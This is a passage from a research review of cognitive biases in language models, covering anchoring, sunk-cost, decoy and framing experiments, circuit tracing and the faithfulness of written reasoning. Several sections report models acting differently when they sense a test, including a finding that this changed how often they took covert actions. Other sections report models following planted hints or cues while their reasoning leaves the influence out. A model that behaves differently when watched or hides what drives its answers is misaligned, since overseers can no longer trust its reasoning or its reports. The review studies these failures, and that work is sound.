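Qwen3-Next switched in 100% of trials with no history, 87% with the neutral history and 23.5% with the dead-end history. Clutter accounts for 13 points of the drop, and the content of the dead end for 63.5. Opus 5 always switched after the neutral history but did so only 85% of the time after the dead end, a drop of 15 points. MiniMax M2.5 showed no drop, and six other models showed drops of 3.6 to 17.4 points. (The researchers couldn't run this comparison on Fable 5, because its safety filter blocked the invented histories.)

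Who the prompt said had done the work made no detectable difference. Qwen3-Next switched 8 points less often when the prompt credited a previous assistant, though that could be chance. These results show no sign of the responsibility effect that Staw reported in people.

The neutral history rules out length as the explanation, but it doesn't show that wasted effort keeps agents on the wrong path. The dead-end record also contains names that look relevant, and nobody has told the agent that they lead nowhere, so it may simply be following its latest lead. The ten searches also didn't count towards its limit of 12 actions, so the agent lost nothing by making them. Giving it the same documents as background notes, with no record of searching, would separate the effect of the leads from that of past effort.

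Agents also keep querying sources that they judge useless. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) replaced search results with irrelevant paragraphs and asked each agent, on a separate copy of the conversation, whether the latest result was useful. The agents rated these results useless 97% to 100% of the time. Yet after five such judgments in a row, five of the seven agents stopped searching and answered on at most 7% of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so on 1 of 284. When the researchers forced it to answer at that point, it got 114 right from memory and what it had already found.

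This looks more like a failure to decide when to stop than a sunk-cost effect. When Zhang and colleagues told the smaller models that they had eight actions, most answers came on the eighth, and doubling the limit moved the answers to the sixteenth. They didn't test whether earlier searches made another one more attractive, which a sunk-cost effect would require.

The original prompt didn't mention any limit or say that an unanswered question counted as wrong, so an agent could reasonably assume that further searching had no downside. But the smaller models still kept going until the deadline after the researchers penalized each search. Under the original prompt, only Claude Sonnet 5 based its decision to stop partly on the evidence. Even so, it used all its actions on 45% of the questions where it should have stopped after five useless results in a row.

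## Do models recognise the framing, and does recognising it correct their advice?

Models can often identify a framing device, but recognising it doesn't reliably stop the device from changing their answers. In a trial with 3,793 people, an AI adviser could point out a decoy and then recommend the option the decoy was meant to promote. When a cue changes a model's answer, the model's written reasoning often doesn't mention the cue.

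Recognising a device can mean four different things. Suppose a shopping assistant reads that a jacket "was $200, now $120". It might:

- name the device when asked, by explaining that the crossed-out price is an anchor
- mention the crossed-out price unprompted while giving advice
- correct for it, by giving the same advice it would have given without the $200
- realise that it is being tested, because the jacket looks like part of an experiment.

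An assistant can do any of these without the others. It can give sound advice without noticing the old price if it judges jackets only by their fabric, and it may still overvalue the jacket after warning the user about anchoring.

### Naming the experiment in the prompt

PsyAgentBench, the set of tests Bose used to compare textbook and invented tasks, also varies whether the prompt names the experiment. In the named condition, the model might read that it is taking part in a study on anchoring bias. In the blind condition, it gets the same task presented as routine work, without psychological terms.

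The textbook scenario for gain/loss framing is a disease outbreak. The model chooses between a sure result and a gamble, and the prompt describes the outcomes as either gains or losses. The invented version replaces the outbreak with failures in a fictional logistics business. The effect is the share of answers choosing the sure option in the gain version minus the share choosing it in the loss version. These are the results for gpt-oss-120b, with about 150 to 160 answers per condition:

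| Effect | Textbook, blind | Textbook, named | Invented, blind | Invented, named | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain/loss framing | 0.02 | 0.62 | 0.02 | 0.79 | About 0.50 |
| Anchoring index | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 1.01 | About 0.49 |
| Sunk cost | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | About 0.35 |

When the prompt named the experiment, the model gambled more often to avoid losses, as people do. It chose the sure option in 99.4% of answers about gains but only 37.5% of answers about losses. In the blind condition, where the prompt did not name the experiment, the model nearly always chose the sure option for both gains and losses.

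Anchoring hardly changed when the prompt had just mentioned anchoring bias. The model still repeated the anchor almost exactly when asked about invented quantities. This is only weak evidence that recognition is useless, because the model had no other information to base an estimate on.

The sunk-cost effect stayed within 2 percentage points of zero in all 12 combinations of label, content and personality that Bose tested. Bose reports that Pagliaro also found weak or negligible sunk-cost effects in eight other models. But Bose's prompts made stopping the obvious choice.

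Chance can't explain a rise from 0.02 to 0.62 with this many answers. The result shows that a label can change how gpt-oss-120b answers this scenario, but not that labels generally make models sensitive to framing. Conformity is the only effect Bose tested on three models. When the prompt described no personality, naming the experiment raised conformity on the textbook task from 0% to 83% in gpt-oss-120b, but conformity stayed below 1% in both Llama models.

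The larger gain/loss effect on invented content is also hard to interpret. It rules out simple reproduction of the textbook's figures, which should have produced a larger effect on the textbook scenario. But Bose used only one scenario of each kind, so the difference between 0.62 and 0.79 could come from the details of the logistics story rather than its novelty.

### Was the label an instruction?

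Telling a model that it is a participant in a famous experiment may amount to asking it to behave as the original participants did. The best evidence for this is the conformity test, in which gpt-oss-120b answered a question about the length of a line after five scripted agents had all given the same wrong answer. In some of its conforming answers, it gave the correct length, then replaced it with the group's answer and explained that it was following the group.

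One sentence about personality in the named prompt could also reverse the gain/loss effect. When that sentence described the model as sceptical, independent-minded and comfortable disagreeing with others, the effect fell to −0.32 on the textbook scenario and −0.46 on the invented one. These swings look more like responses to instructions than a stable bias that the label exposed.

But treating the experiment's name as an instruction doesn't explain every result. If gpt-oss-120b acts out whatever experiment the prompt names, naming should also have produced anchoring on familiar facts and a sunk-cost effect, since both are well-known findings, but it produced neither. The right answer was clear in the sunk-cost prompts, but it was also clear from the lines in the conformity test, where the model still answered wrongly.

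Bose suggests trying a wrong label, such as calling the conformity task a study of anchoring. If gpt-oss-120b still conformed, any mention of an experiment might be enough to change its behaviour. If it stopped conforming, the name of the effect was probably acting as an instruction.

Unlike a warning, a label also gives the model no reason to think that the user wants unbiased advice, so a larger effect after naming doesn't show that recognition backfires. Even an explicit warning may not help. In Valkanova and Yordanov's hiring study, a warning that explained the decoy effect made no significant difference on average.

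### Realising that it is a test

A model may work out that it is being tested even when the prompt doesn't say so. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for signs of this inside six open models. They compared each model's internal activity on paired prompts, one saying that the model was talking to a real user and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. They then checked whether the same difference in activity separated benchmark questions from ordinary conversations.

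It did so moderately well. With the best layer of each model, a randomly chosen benchmark question looked more test-like than a randomly chosen conversation over 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Yet the models rarely mentioned being tested. A second model, which graded their output, found no sign of such awareness in at least 93.9% of cases. The questions that looked most test-like internally were also not much more likely to prompt a comment about testing, since the correlation never exceeded 0.19. (Benchmark questions differ from ordinary conversations in subject and style, so the internal signal may partly reflect those differences.)

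A model that suspects it is being tested may still answer the same way. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found only a weak link between detecting a test and changing behaviour, though it examined just one model's behaviour in depth. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes mixed evidence from experiments that add or remove statements about being tested in a model's written reasoning. These edits had at most small effects on the answers of open reasoning models in one study, but changed how often models took covert actions in another.

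Much of this research uses safety and honesty tests, so it provides little evidence about anchors or decoys. In a framing experiment, a model that suspects it is being tested might give the textbook rational answer or the answer a typical participant would give, and it is unclear which is more likely. In Bose's gain/loss test, the label moved gpt-oss-120b towards the typical participant's answer.

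### Advice to 3,793 people

Most users care more about whether a model's advice helps them decide than about whether the model can pass a bias test. In August 2025, the Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a consultancy that began as a unit of the British government, tested whether such advice helps and reported the results in *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025). Adults in the UK and US answered a series of questions, some with help from an assistant called Pip, which ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

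BIT randomly assigned participants to four groups. The first had no assistant, and the second could click to open one. The third saw the assistant's advice by default and had to send it at least one message before answering. The fourth also had to use the assistant, but it was instructed to ask reflective questions instead of giving answers.

Each question came in two versions, and the table shows how much the answers differed between them. Most of these figures are calculated from BIT's regressions, which adjust for characteristics such as age and income:

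| Difference between the two versions | No assistant | Click to open | Advice shown | Reflective questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost: share staying with a hotel booking | 29 points | 23 points | 16 points | 24 points |
| Anchoring: median estimate | 24,000 | 9,600 | 2,000 | 19,600 |
| Decoy: fall in share choosing the cheap option | 10 points | 18 points | 30 points | 17 points |

**Sunk cost.** Participants had booked a hotel room for a club meeting and then heard that a library was offering a better room for free. They had already paid the hotel either $300 or a $30 deposit with another $270 due on the day, and neither payment was refundable. Pip advised choosing the library regardless of past spending. In the $300 version, showing participants this advice cut the share who stayed with the hotel from about 52% to 32%.

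The 29-point gap isn't purely a sunk-cost effect, because staying with the hotel costs another $270 in one version and nothing in the other. Someone who dislikes changing plans could reasonably stay when the room is already paid for but leave when $270 is still due.

**Anchoring.** Participants said whether the number of babies born each day in the US was above or below a figure, then estimated the number. The figure was 100 or 50,000, and the question said that it was random. Without Pip, the median estimate was about 600 after the low anchor and 24,000 after the high one, an anchoring index of nearly 0.5. With Pip's advice shown, the medians were roughly 8,800 and 9,700. The correct answer is about 9,900. (These two medians come from BIT's regression table and differ by only about 800, while its chart gives the shift as 2,000.)

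Pip probably helped mainly by supplying the answer. With the reflective version, which was told not to do this, the anchor still shifted estimates by about 19,600, not significantly less than without an assistant. An adviser that knows the number of births can correct the user's estimate without recognising the anchor. Pip's instructions for this question also invited it to mention how the first part might affect the second, so the trial doesn't test whether the model would have noticed the anchor unprompted.

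**Decoy.** The magazine question offered an online subscription for $59 or a print-and-online subscription for $125. Half the participants also saw a decoy, print alone for $125. Without an assistant, adding the decoy did not increase the share choosing print-and-online. The decoy effect grew when participants saw Pip's advice.

BIT found a likely reason when it tried out the assistant. Pip could identify the decoy and explain that it pushes people towards the print-and-online subscription. It then called that subscription the most logical choice on "a direct comparison", repeating the argument that makes the decoy work. Print-and-online does beat print alone at the same price, but that has no bearing on whether print is worth another $66 to someone who could read everything online.

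BIT's measure may overstate how far Pip steered people to the target. The measure is the fall in the cheap option's share, so it includes anyone who switched to the decoy. Without an assistant, the cheap option lost 10 points and the target gained nothing, so the people who switched must have chosen the decoy. Given Pip's advice, most of the additional switchers probably chose the target, but the share choosing the target would be a more direct measure.

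Pip's advice was most useful where one answer was clearly right. The library was better and free, and the number of births is a matter of fact. BIT also tested outcome bias, which means judging a decision only by how it turned out. Taxi drivers had to choose between a route that made 11% of drivers late and one that made 15% late. When they heard that the better route had just made them late, the share choosing the worse route rose by 32 percentage points without an assistant but by only 10 with Pip's advice. The magazine question has no single right answer because the best subscription depends on how much the reader values print, so Pip would have had to ask about that to give good advice.

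Dropout rates differed between the groups, which makes all of these comparisons less certain. In the group without an assistant, 94% of participants finished, compared with 83% of those who could click to open Pip, 70% of those shown its advice and 65% of those who got reflective questions. People who finished were younger, less likely to have a job and more likely to have an above-median income than those who left.

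To calculate how far dropout could distort the results, BIT discarded people from the groups with better completion rates. Matching the completion rate of the group shown advice meant discarding about a quarter of the group without an assistant. In the worst case, where the people discarded are those who would change the result most, some of the effects could shrink substantially or even reverse. Real dropout is unlikely to be so unfavourable, and it is hard to see how it could have brought both median estimates of daily births so close to the truth. Dropout is a more serious concern for the 13-point reduction in the sunk-cost gap.

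The benefit also seems to have ended with the advice. When BIT later gave everyone a decoy question about gym classes and a sunk-cost question about a cinema ticket, without an assistant, neither effect differed significantly in size between the groups. A few minutes with an adviser apparently didn't teach people to recognise the devices in new questions.

### Correcting too much

A model can also wrongly identify a framing device. When the magazine offer had no decoy, Pip sometimes described the $125 subscription as an anchor that made the $59 one look cheap, and recommended the $59 one. BIT considered this a misuse of the concept, and a higher price alone doesn't make an option an anchor, since any choice between two prices includes a higher one. Pip's mistake also helps explain why the decoy effect grew, since Pip favoured the cheaper subscription without the decoy and the more expensive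 one with it.

*The Long Road to the Same Answer* found what may be another case of overcorrection. Seven models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1, answered five pairs of gain/loss scenarios from Malberg and colleagues' benchmark. Scores ranged from −1 to 1, with positive scores for shifts in the direction expected of people. The models averaged −0.34, meaning the change in wording moved their answers about a third of the answer scale in the opposite direction. The framing effect was negative in all seven models, while the anchoring effect was positive in all seven and averaged 0.16.

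Training models to sound rational may have made them overcorrect for the usual human response. The study did not test this, and the result could also reflect the small sample of five scenarios or the benchmark's coding, since the sign of every score depends on which direction the benchmark coded as human. Bose's blind prompts, which used different scenarios, produced almost no gain/loss effect in either direction.

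Reading the models' reasoning would help show whether recognising the framing causes the reversals. If only the answers that mention the framing reverse, overcorrection becomes more plausible. If answers with and without a mention reverse equally often, recognition is probably not the cause.

### Does the written reasoning admit the influence?

A reasoning model's intermediate steps might be expected to show whether a cue affected the answer. Researchers usually test this by adding a cue to a prompt, keeping the cases in which the answer changed, and calculating

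admission rate = changed answers whose reasoning credits the cue ÷ all changed answers

Some answers change through random variation, so even completely candid reasoning may not score 100%. Suppose a model changes 40% of its answers when a cue is present, but would have changed 10% anyway. About a quarter of the changed answers then have nothing to do with the cue, so the highest score we could expect is about 75%.

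The early evidence comes from models that wrote out reasoning only when asked. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment by Turpin and colleagues, who arranged the example questions in a prompt so that the correct option was always in the same position. Models chose wrong answers that fit the pattern and justified them in detail. Such cues reduced accuracy by as much as 36%.

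Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) extended this work to reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. The researchers planted hints to the answers in multiple-choice questions. The models often adopted the hinted answer without acknowledging the hint, and they acknowledged some kinds of hint as little as 25% of the time, according to *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026).

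Many services show only the final answer, so users may not see everything the model acknowledges in its reasoning. *Lie to Me* (2026) found that open reasoning models often acknowledged a hint in their reasoning but left it out of the answer. Even DeepSeek-R1, one of the two most consistent models, acknowledged hints in its reasoning 95.5% of the time but in its answers only 72.5% of the time. These rates come from a keyword search, which doesn't distinguish crediting a hint from merely mentioning it.

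Duzan and Cooper Stickland (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, tested influences closer to a seller's pitch than exam hints are. They gave models everyday choices, such as booking a flight, with casual remarks about money or time already spent, an option's popularity and other matters. The remarks switched 31% to 53% of answers, depending on the model. In only about 16% of those switches did the models acknowledge the remark's influence in their reasoning. The 16% figure covers every kind of remark, so the rate for sunk costs alone could be quite different.

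### Mentioning a cue and deciding to use it

In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested cues that revealed a user's outlook, such as political views, either in the user's message or in a document that a software tool returned. A model can mention such a cue without revealing that it acted on it, so they counted only reasoning that stated a decision to tailor the answer.

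When asked directly, each of the 11 models tested this way identified the user's side from these cues more than 80% of the time. But in the main experiment, all 15 models were less likely to state a decision to use the cue when it arrived through a tool, by 8 to 77 percentage points. Models were also less likely to do so when they had to infer the preference from raw material, such as emails, than when a summary spelled it out.

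This matters for shopping agents, which receive product pages through tools. An agent might mention a best-seller badge on a page less often in its reasoning than the same claim in a user's message, though Gema and colleagues did not test badges or prices.

Awareness of being tested doesn't explain the gap. Most of the models rarely wrote that they were being evaluated. The researchers excluded answers that mentioned being evaluated from the main comparison, but including them made almost no difference.

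The results may still overstate hidden influence. Each issue had only two sides, and an answer counted as following the cue whenever it took the user's side. The researchers kept only cases in which the model had not taken a firm position without the cue, but some answers could still have matched the user's side by coincidence. In those cases, reasoning that doesn't mention a decision to follow the user would be accurate.

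Paired prompts deal with this problem better. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on hiring, loan and university admission decisions. They changed one attribute of an application at a time and examined the cases where the decision flipped. They called a bias unmentioned if the change had a statistically significant effect and the model's reasoning cited the attribute in no more than 30% of the flipped cases.

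Two loan applications given to Claude Sonnet 4 differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. The model rejected one, giving the debt-to-income ratio as the reason, and approved the other on the grounds that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Either explanation, read alone, looks like an ordinary financial argument. Overall, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where changing that sentence changed the decision.

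Models also differ in which factors they leave out of their explanations. In the hiring task, QwQ-32B favoured applicants who spoke Spanish by 4 percentage points but seldom cited this as a reason. The other six models cited it too often for it to count as unmentioned. Speaking Spanish may be a good qualification, so QwQ-32B's decisions may have been sound even though it failed to explain them.

Admission rates from different studies aren't directly comparable. Arcuschin and colleagues count reasoning that says religion is "not a factor" as citing religion, whereas Duzan and Cooper Stickland don't count a remark that the model brings up only to dismiss. This difference matters for framing devices because a model that writes "I'll ignore the crossed-out price" has mentioned the anchor but may not have corrected for it.

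No published study appears to have measured how often models' reasoning mentions the influence of an anchor or a reference price. The usual method is hard to apply to numerical estimates, because an anchor shifts an estimate instead of changing a choice. If a model values a bicycle at $440 after seeing a $600 anchor, that answer alone doesn't show whether it would have said $400 without the anchor.

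Comparing groups of answers would get around this. Researchers could show a model a high or a low random number, collect several hundred estimates, sort them by whether the reasoning ignores the number, dismisses it or uses it, and calculate an anchoring index for each group. An index near zero among the answers that dismiss the number would suggest that the model had set it aside. If the index were as high there as in the other groups, dismissing the number would not have reduced its influence. Researchers would not control which answers mention the number, so the groups may differ in other ways, such as item difficulty. Comparing answers to the same item would remove much of that problem, and instructing the model to restate the number would test whether mentioning it has any effect of its own.

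## Why do anchors pull a model's answer?

Researchers can partly trace how an irrelevant number affects a model's answer, but they can't yet explain why the model gives the number any weight. Anchors have less effect when the model is confident, even when it is wrong. Training changes both the size of the effect and the path it takes through the model. The argument that any system that reads in sequence must be prone to anchoring has serious gaps. Nearly all research on internal causes concerns anchoring, and researchers know much less about the other framing devices.

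### Questions that reliably show the effect

*Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* introduces SynAnchors, a set of 100 questions for studying anchoring. DeepSeek-R1 drafted the questions from human examples. Annotators then removed questions that models were likely to have memorised, and they looked up the answers.

Sixty of the questions have two steps, such as answering whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords and then estimating the number. The researchers asked each question 100 times with a high anchor and 100 times with a low one. They counted it as anchored if the estimates differed significantly and the anchoring index was above 0.4, the lower end of the usual human range. In the other 40 questions, the model reads an unrelated number first, such as a slot machine stopping on 114 before a question about a pelican's weight. The researchers counted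 these as anchored if the number changed the answers significantly and by more than 20% on average.

| Model | Two-step questions anchored | Unrelated-number questions anchored |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 48% | 68% |
| Mistral 7B | 63% | 34% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 37% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 32% | 15% |
| Qwen3-235B (reasoning) | 33% | 5% |

The larger models were much better at ignoring unrelated numbers, but only somewhat better on the two-step questions, which force the model to use the anchor. Across both kinds of question, DeepSeek-R1 was anchored 25% of the time and GPT-4o 27%, so reasoning helped only a little here.

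The test for unrelated numbers doesn't check direction, so a number that pushed estimates away from itself would also count as an anchor. The 20% threshold also uses the absolute difference between individual answers, and a model whose answers vary widely by chance can pass it easily. That may exaggerate the rates for the smallest models.

### Copying internal values from one run into another

A language model processes a prompt in a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has a list of internal values. A mechanism called attention updates them with information from other tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes each token separately. Activation patching tests which of these values matter by copying them between runs. The SynAnchors researchers used three runs:

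1. In the clean run, the model reads the full prompt, including the anchor, and the researchers save all its internal values.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the key words, such as the anchor, "higher", "lower" and the subject of the question, which changes the answer.
3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but copy back the saved values for one word at one layer.

If the answer moves back towards the clean one, the copied values matter. The researchers repeated the third run for different words and layers, and measured

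recovery = distance(clean, corrupted) − distance(clean, restored)

where the distance (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) is between the probabilities that two runs give to the next token of the answer.

The researchers did this with Llama 3.1 8B on ten questions where it had shown anchoring. In the model's attention parts, the anchor and the words "higher" and "lower" mattered about as much as the subject of the question. These words and the anchor mattered only before the middle layers, so they describe anchoring as shallow.

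That doesn't mean the model settles its answer early, because the values at the anchor's position can affect the answer only until the model has copied their information to later positions. After that, restoring them does nothing, even if the information still affects the answer from those positions. The noise also hides what the question is about, so the test shows which words the answer depends on in general, not which ones cause the shift towards the anchor.

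### Which connections carry the anchor?

Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) made a cleaner comparison in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*. They used 100 questions, each with nine possible answers, including the correct one, a low anchor and a high anchor. The prompt opened with a slot machine showing one of the anchors, and a control prompt replaced that number with Xs of the same token length. They tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, each before and after instruction tuning.

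On average, all four models' answers moved towards the irrelevant numbers used as anchors. The tuned Qwen's answers moved furthest, by 20% of the range of options for high anchors and 14% for low ones. But when it had only two options to choose from, its average answer moved away from the anchor, whether high or low.

To trace the effect, the researchers used the gap between the model's score for the correct answer and its score for the anchor (the model converts these scores into probabilities). Activation patching would need a separate run for every connection inside the model. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once:

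estimated effect = (value with anchor − value without it) × change in the gap per unit of that value

If a value is 0.2 higher with the anchor, and each unit of it lowers the gap by 3, the estimated effect is −0.6. This treats the relationship as a straight line, so the researchers checked the results with real patching. They kept the highest-ranked connections, called a circuit, as they were in the control run and replaced everything else with values from the anchored run. Then

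share recovered = (gap with circuit kept − gap in anchored run) ÷ (gap in control run − gap in anchored run)

Suppose the gap is 5 without the anchor and 2 with it. A circuit that brings it back to 4.7 recovers 90% of the effect. The table shows the results for circuits containing 5% of the connections:

| Model tested | Anchor | Its own circuit | Circuit found with the opposite anchor | Circuit found in the model's other version |
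|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, untuned | Low | 92% | 99% | 29% |
| Qwen, tuned | Low | 89% | 174% | 186% |
| Llama, untuned | Low | 68% | 69% | 41% |
| Llama, tuned | Low | 41% | 81% | 17% |
| Qwen, untuned | High | 100% | 99% | 110% |
| Qwen, tuned | High | 107% | 46% | 88% |
| Llama, untuned | High | 86% | 87% | 100% |
| Llama, tuned | High | 86% | 64% | 57% |

(The "other version" of a tuned model is the untuned one, and vice versa. Figures above 100% mean that the circuit overshot.)

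Equally large random sets of connections recovered almost nothing, so these circuits account for much of the effect. Owusu and colleagues mainly report a score averaged over circuit sizes, and the models' own circuits score 0.92 to 0.97. This score is inflated, because a circuit that recovered nothing until it included every connection would still get about 0.25.

The researchers conclude that low and high anchors use largely the same pathways within a model. About two-thirds of the connections are shared, and in the untuned models each circuit works almost equally well for the opposite anchor. The tuned models are less consistent. For low anchors in the tuned Llama, the circuit found with high anchors did better than the one found with low anchors, which suggests that the ranking is imprecise. Circuits carried over less reliably between the tuned and untuned versions of a model, and the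 researchers didn't test whether circuits carry over between Qwen and Llama.

The effect is concentrated in earlier layers in the Llama family but spread over the middle and later layers in the Qwen family. The SynAnchors study also found it concentrated in earlier layers, but it patched only a Llama model, and the Qwen results show that this finding does not hold for all language models.

The mapped connections might carry any number in a prompt, so the map doesn't explain why the model uses an irrelevant one. Repeating the test with an expert's estimate in place of the slot machine would show whether the model uses separate connections for relevant numbers.

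### Crediting the anchor without looking inside

Valencia-Clavijo (2025), in *Anchors in the Machine*, a study from November 2025 that has since been revised, measured the anchor's influence from the prompt alone. It covers six small, older models, from GPT-2 to Llama 2 7B. Each prompt had four parts: an opening scene, a higher-or-lower question, a request for an estimate, and the anchor. The models gave a probability to each answer from 0% to 100%, with every combination of the four parts present or missing. The anchor's attribution score for an answer is

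average of [log probability with the anchor − log probability without it]

over the eight combinations of the other parts. (This is called a Banzhaf value, after a method for measuring voting power.)

Higher anchors mostly raised the models' average estimates, but the attribution scores often did not match this shift. In GPT-Neo-125M, estimates frequently rose with the high anchor while the anchor's attribution score fell.

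The disagreement probably has more to do with how the score is calculated than with anchoring. Valencia-Clavijo averaged the attribution over all 101 answers before comparing high and low anchors. If the high anchor raised the log probability of every answer by the same amount, the score would rise but the estimate would not change. The estimate could also rise without changing the score, if the anchor made high answers more likely and low ones less likely. A better score would compare the anchor's contribution to high answers with its contribution to low ones. Valencia-Clavijo makes no claim about what happens inside the models.

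### Confidence protects, even when it is misplaced

Models that know an answer tend to ignore random numbers, but an earlier study by Owusu and Feldman, *Anchoring depends on confidence and post-training in language models* (2026), suggests that confidence protects them rather than knowledge. As Owusu and colleagues summarise the study, models can resist an anchor when they are confidently wrong, while models with low confidence remain susceptible even when they are accurate.

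The same anchor could change an uncertain answer but not a confident one. Suppose an anchor multiplies the odds of its answer, relative to the model's first choice, by five. If the model starts with 99% on its first choice and 1% on the anchor's answer, the anchor's share rises to only about 5%. If it starts with 60% and 40%, the anchor's share rises to about 77% and the model changes its answer. The calculation is the same whether or not the first choice was correct.

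A model may have learned to rely on information in the prompt when it is uncertain, which is often sensible, without learning well enough which numbers to ignore.

Because confidence matters, a model's accuracy is also a poor guide to how susceptible it is to anchors. A model might answer 90% of a set of questions correctly but only slightly prefer the right answer on many of them, so an anchor could change a large share of its answers.

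### What training contributes

Post-training is everything developers do after a model's initial training on text, including instruction tuning. In the pathway study, it made the anchors' effect on the score gap about three times as large in Qwen and between four and seven times as large in Llama. Its effect on the models' answers was less consistent. Tuned Qwen's answers moved further towards the anchors on average than untuned Qwen's, but on fewer questions. With low anchors, the number of answers that moved in the expected direction fell from 98 to 75 out of 100. Tuned Llama's answers moved further towards low anchors than untuned Llama's, but less far towards high ones. A larger change in scores can produce a smaller change in answers if tuning also makes the model more confident in its first choice.

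These tendencies seem to come at least partly from pretraining. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, took two open models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and tuned each on its own instruction data and on the other's. They repeated the training with three random seeds and measured 32 biases, including anchoring. Models with the same pretraining had more similar patterns of bias than models with the same instruction data. Versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had tuned gave the same result.

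This is consistent with the idea that models pick up anchoring from human text. The support is only indirect because the comparison covers the whole pattern of biases, and anchoring could be an exception. Models with the same initial training also share an architecture, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the text from the effect of the architecture.

### Must a system that reads in sequence be anchored?

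Wu, Guo and Yiu (2026), in *Bias by Necessity*, a paper from May 2026, argue that the design itself makes anchoring unavoidable. They start from three premises about a language model:

- Attention is never negative, and at least one word pays some attention to an earlier word.
- No word can attend to a later one, a restriction called causal masking.
- The output depends on both the content of the words and their positions.

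Intuitively, early words receive more attention because more words can attend to them. In a three-word prompt where each word divides its attention equally among itself and the words before it, the first word receives 1 + 1/2 + 1/3, or about 1.83 units, while the last receives 1/3. Wu and colleagues conclude that an earlier word always receives more attention than a later one.

The premises don't imply this. If each of the first two words attends only to itself and the third attends only to the second, the first word receives 1 unit of attention and the second receives 2, without breaking any premise. The proof works only if later words give equal attention to the two positions being compared, which the premises don't require.

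Other theoretical work reaches a more qualified conclusion. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) finds that causal masking favours early positions in deep networks, but that common ways of encoding the distance between words partly offset this. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) finds that the competing effects often give the beginning and end of a prompt more influence than the middle, in a U-shaped pattern.

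Even if models favor early information, that would not explain numerical anchoring. Wu and colleagues define anchoring as an estimate that rises with the anchor, but they prove only that the answer must carry some information about the anchor, which would also be true of a model that moved away from every anchor.

Even that weaker claim doesn't follow from the theorem's two premises, about attention and masking. A model could attend to the anchor and still answer "27 days" whatever the anchor was, so the answer would reveal nothing about the anchor. The paper's estimate of the minimum information, 3.2 nats for a typical model, is also impossible in a standard experiment, where two equally likely anchors provide at most ln 2, or about 0.69 nats.

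The paper's experiments support a narrower claim, that anchors have more effect the earlier they appear. They tested 12 models from the generation of GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini 1.5 on eight-sentence passages with the anchor in different places. The paper's predicted curve explained 89% of the variation in the effect, compared with 74% for a straight line. But all of these models process text in sequence, so the experiments can't show that this caused the effect. Repeating them on T5, which lets every word of a question attend to every other, would help.

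Results from newer models suggest that reading text in sequence doesn't make a large anchoring effect unavoidable. In Jhang's experiment, Qwen3-8B followed random numbers almost completely, while gpt-oss-120b, which also reads in sequence, hardly followed them at all. The two models differ in size and training, and Qwen3-8B answered without reasoning first. Anchors may still have a tiny influence on every model that reads this way.

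### The other devices

Researchers seem not to have traced the internal causes of decoy effects or of responses to opportunity-cost reminders. There is a little indirect evidence about the causes of the sunk-cost effect. Bose suggests that models may lack a counterpart to the pride and anticipated regret that help explain this effect in people, but accepts that behavioural experiments alone can't establish this.

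*CogBias* examined the internal values of two models, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5-72B, for signs of a group of judgment biases that includes anchoring and sunk costs. A simple classifier could use these values to tell "biased" from "unbiased" prompts with 99.8% accuracy. However, the prompts differed in whether they advised the model to trust or question mental shortcuts, so the classifier may have detected the advice rather than the bias. Subtracting the internal pattern that separated the two kinds of prompt reduced bias, but so did subtracting random patterns, and the learned patterns did only 1.6% better across all the biases tested. Because the study pools several biases, it also doesn't show whether sunk costs and anchors work in the same way.

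The closest study to sunk costs concerns past gains and losses. People tend to take more risk after a loss that is still open, such as a fall in a share they haven't sold, and less after one they have settled. Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, found that language models' bets also changed when a gain or loss was described as open or settled, but not in the way people's do. They could read this distinction from the internal state of Gemma 3 4B, a small open-weight model.

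They then strengthened or reversed that internal signal while the model chose how much to bet, from 1 to 1,000 Swiss francs. The average bet rose slightly both times, by about 12 francs when they pushed the signal towards "open" and by 7 when they pushed it equally hard towards "settled", and the median change was zero. If the signal controlled the choice, opposite pushes should have moved the bets in opposite directions. Gemma evidently represented whether the loss was settled, but that signal didn't reliably control how much it bet.

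## What makes models less susceptible?

The surest remedy is to keep the anchor, decoy or mention of past spending out of the prompt. Other remedies researchers have tried work only partly, or only against some techniques. Larger models are generally less susceptible, while longer reasoning seems to help mainly when the answer can be calculated. Telling a model to be unbiased sometimes makes it overcorrect.

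### Larger models and fuller prompts

The broadest test, *The Bias is in the Details* (September 2025), covers 45 models and about 2.8 million answers. Psychologists helped write its 220 scenarios, which test for eight biases, including anchoring and framing. One framing question offers two equally qualified surgeons, one with an 11% mortality rate and the other with an 83% success rate. Choosing the second counts as biased, because the first surgeon's success rate is 89%. Averaged over the eight biases, the share of biased answers ranged from 17.8% for o4-mini to 57.3% for Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has only half a billion parameters.

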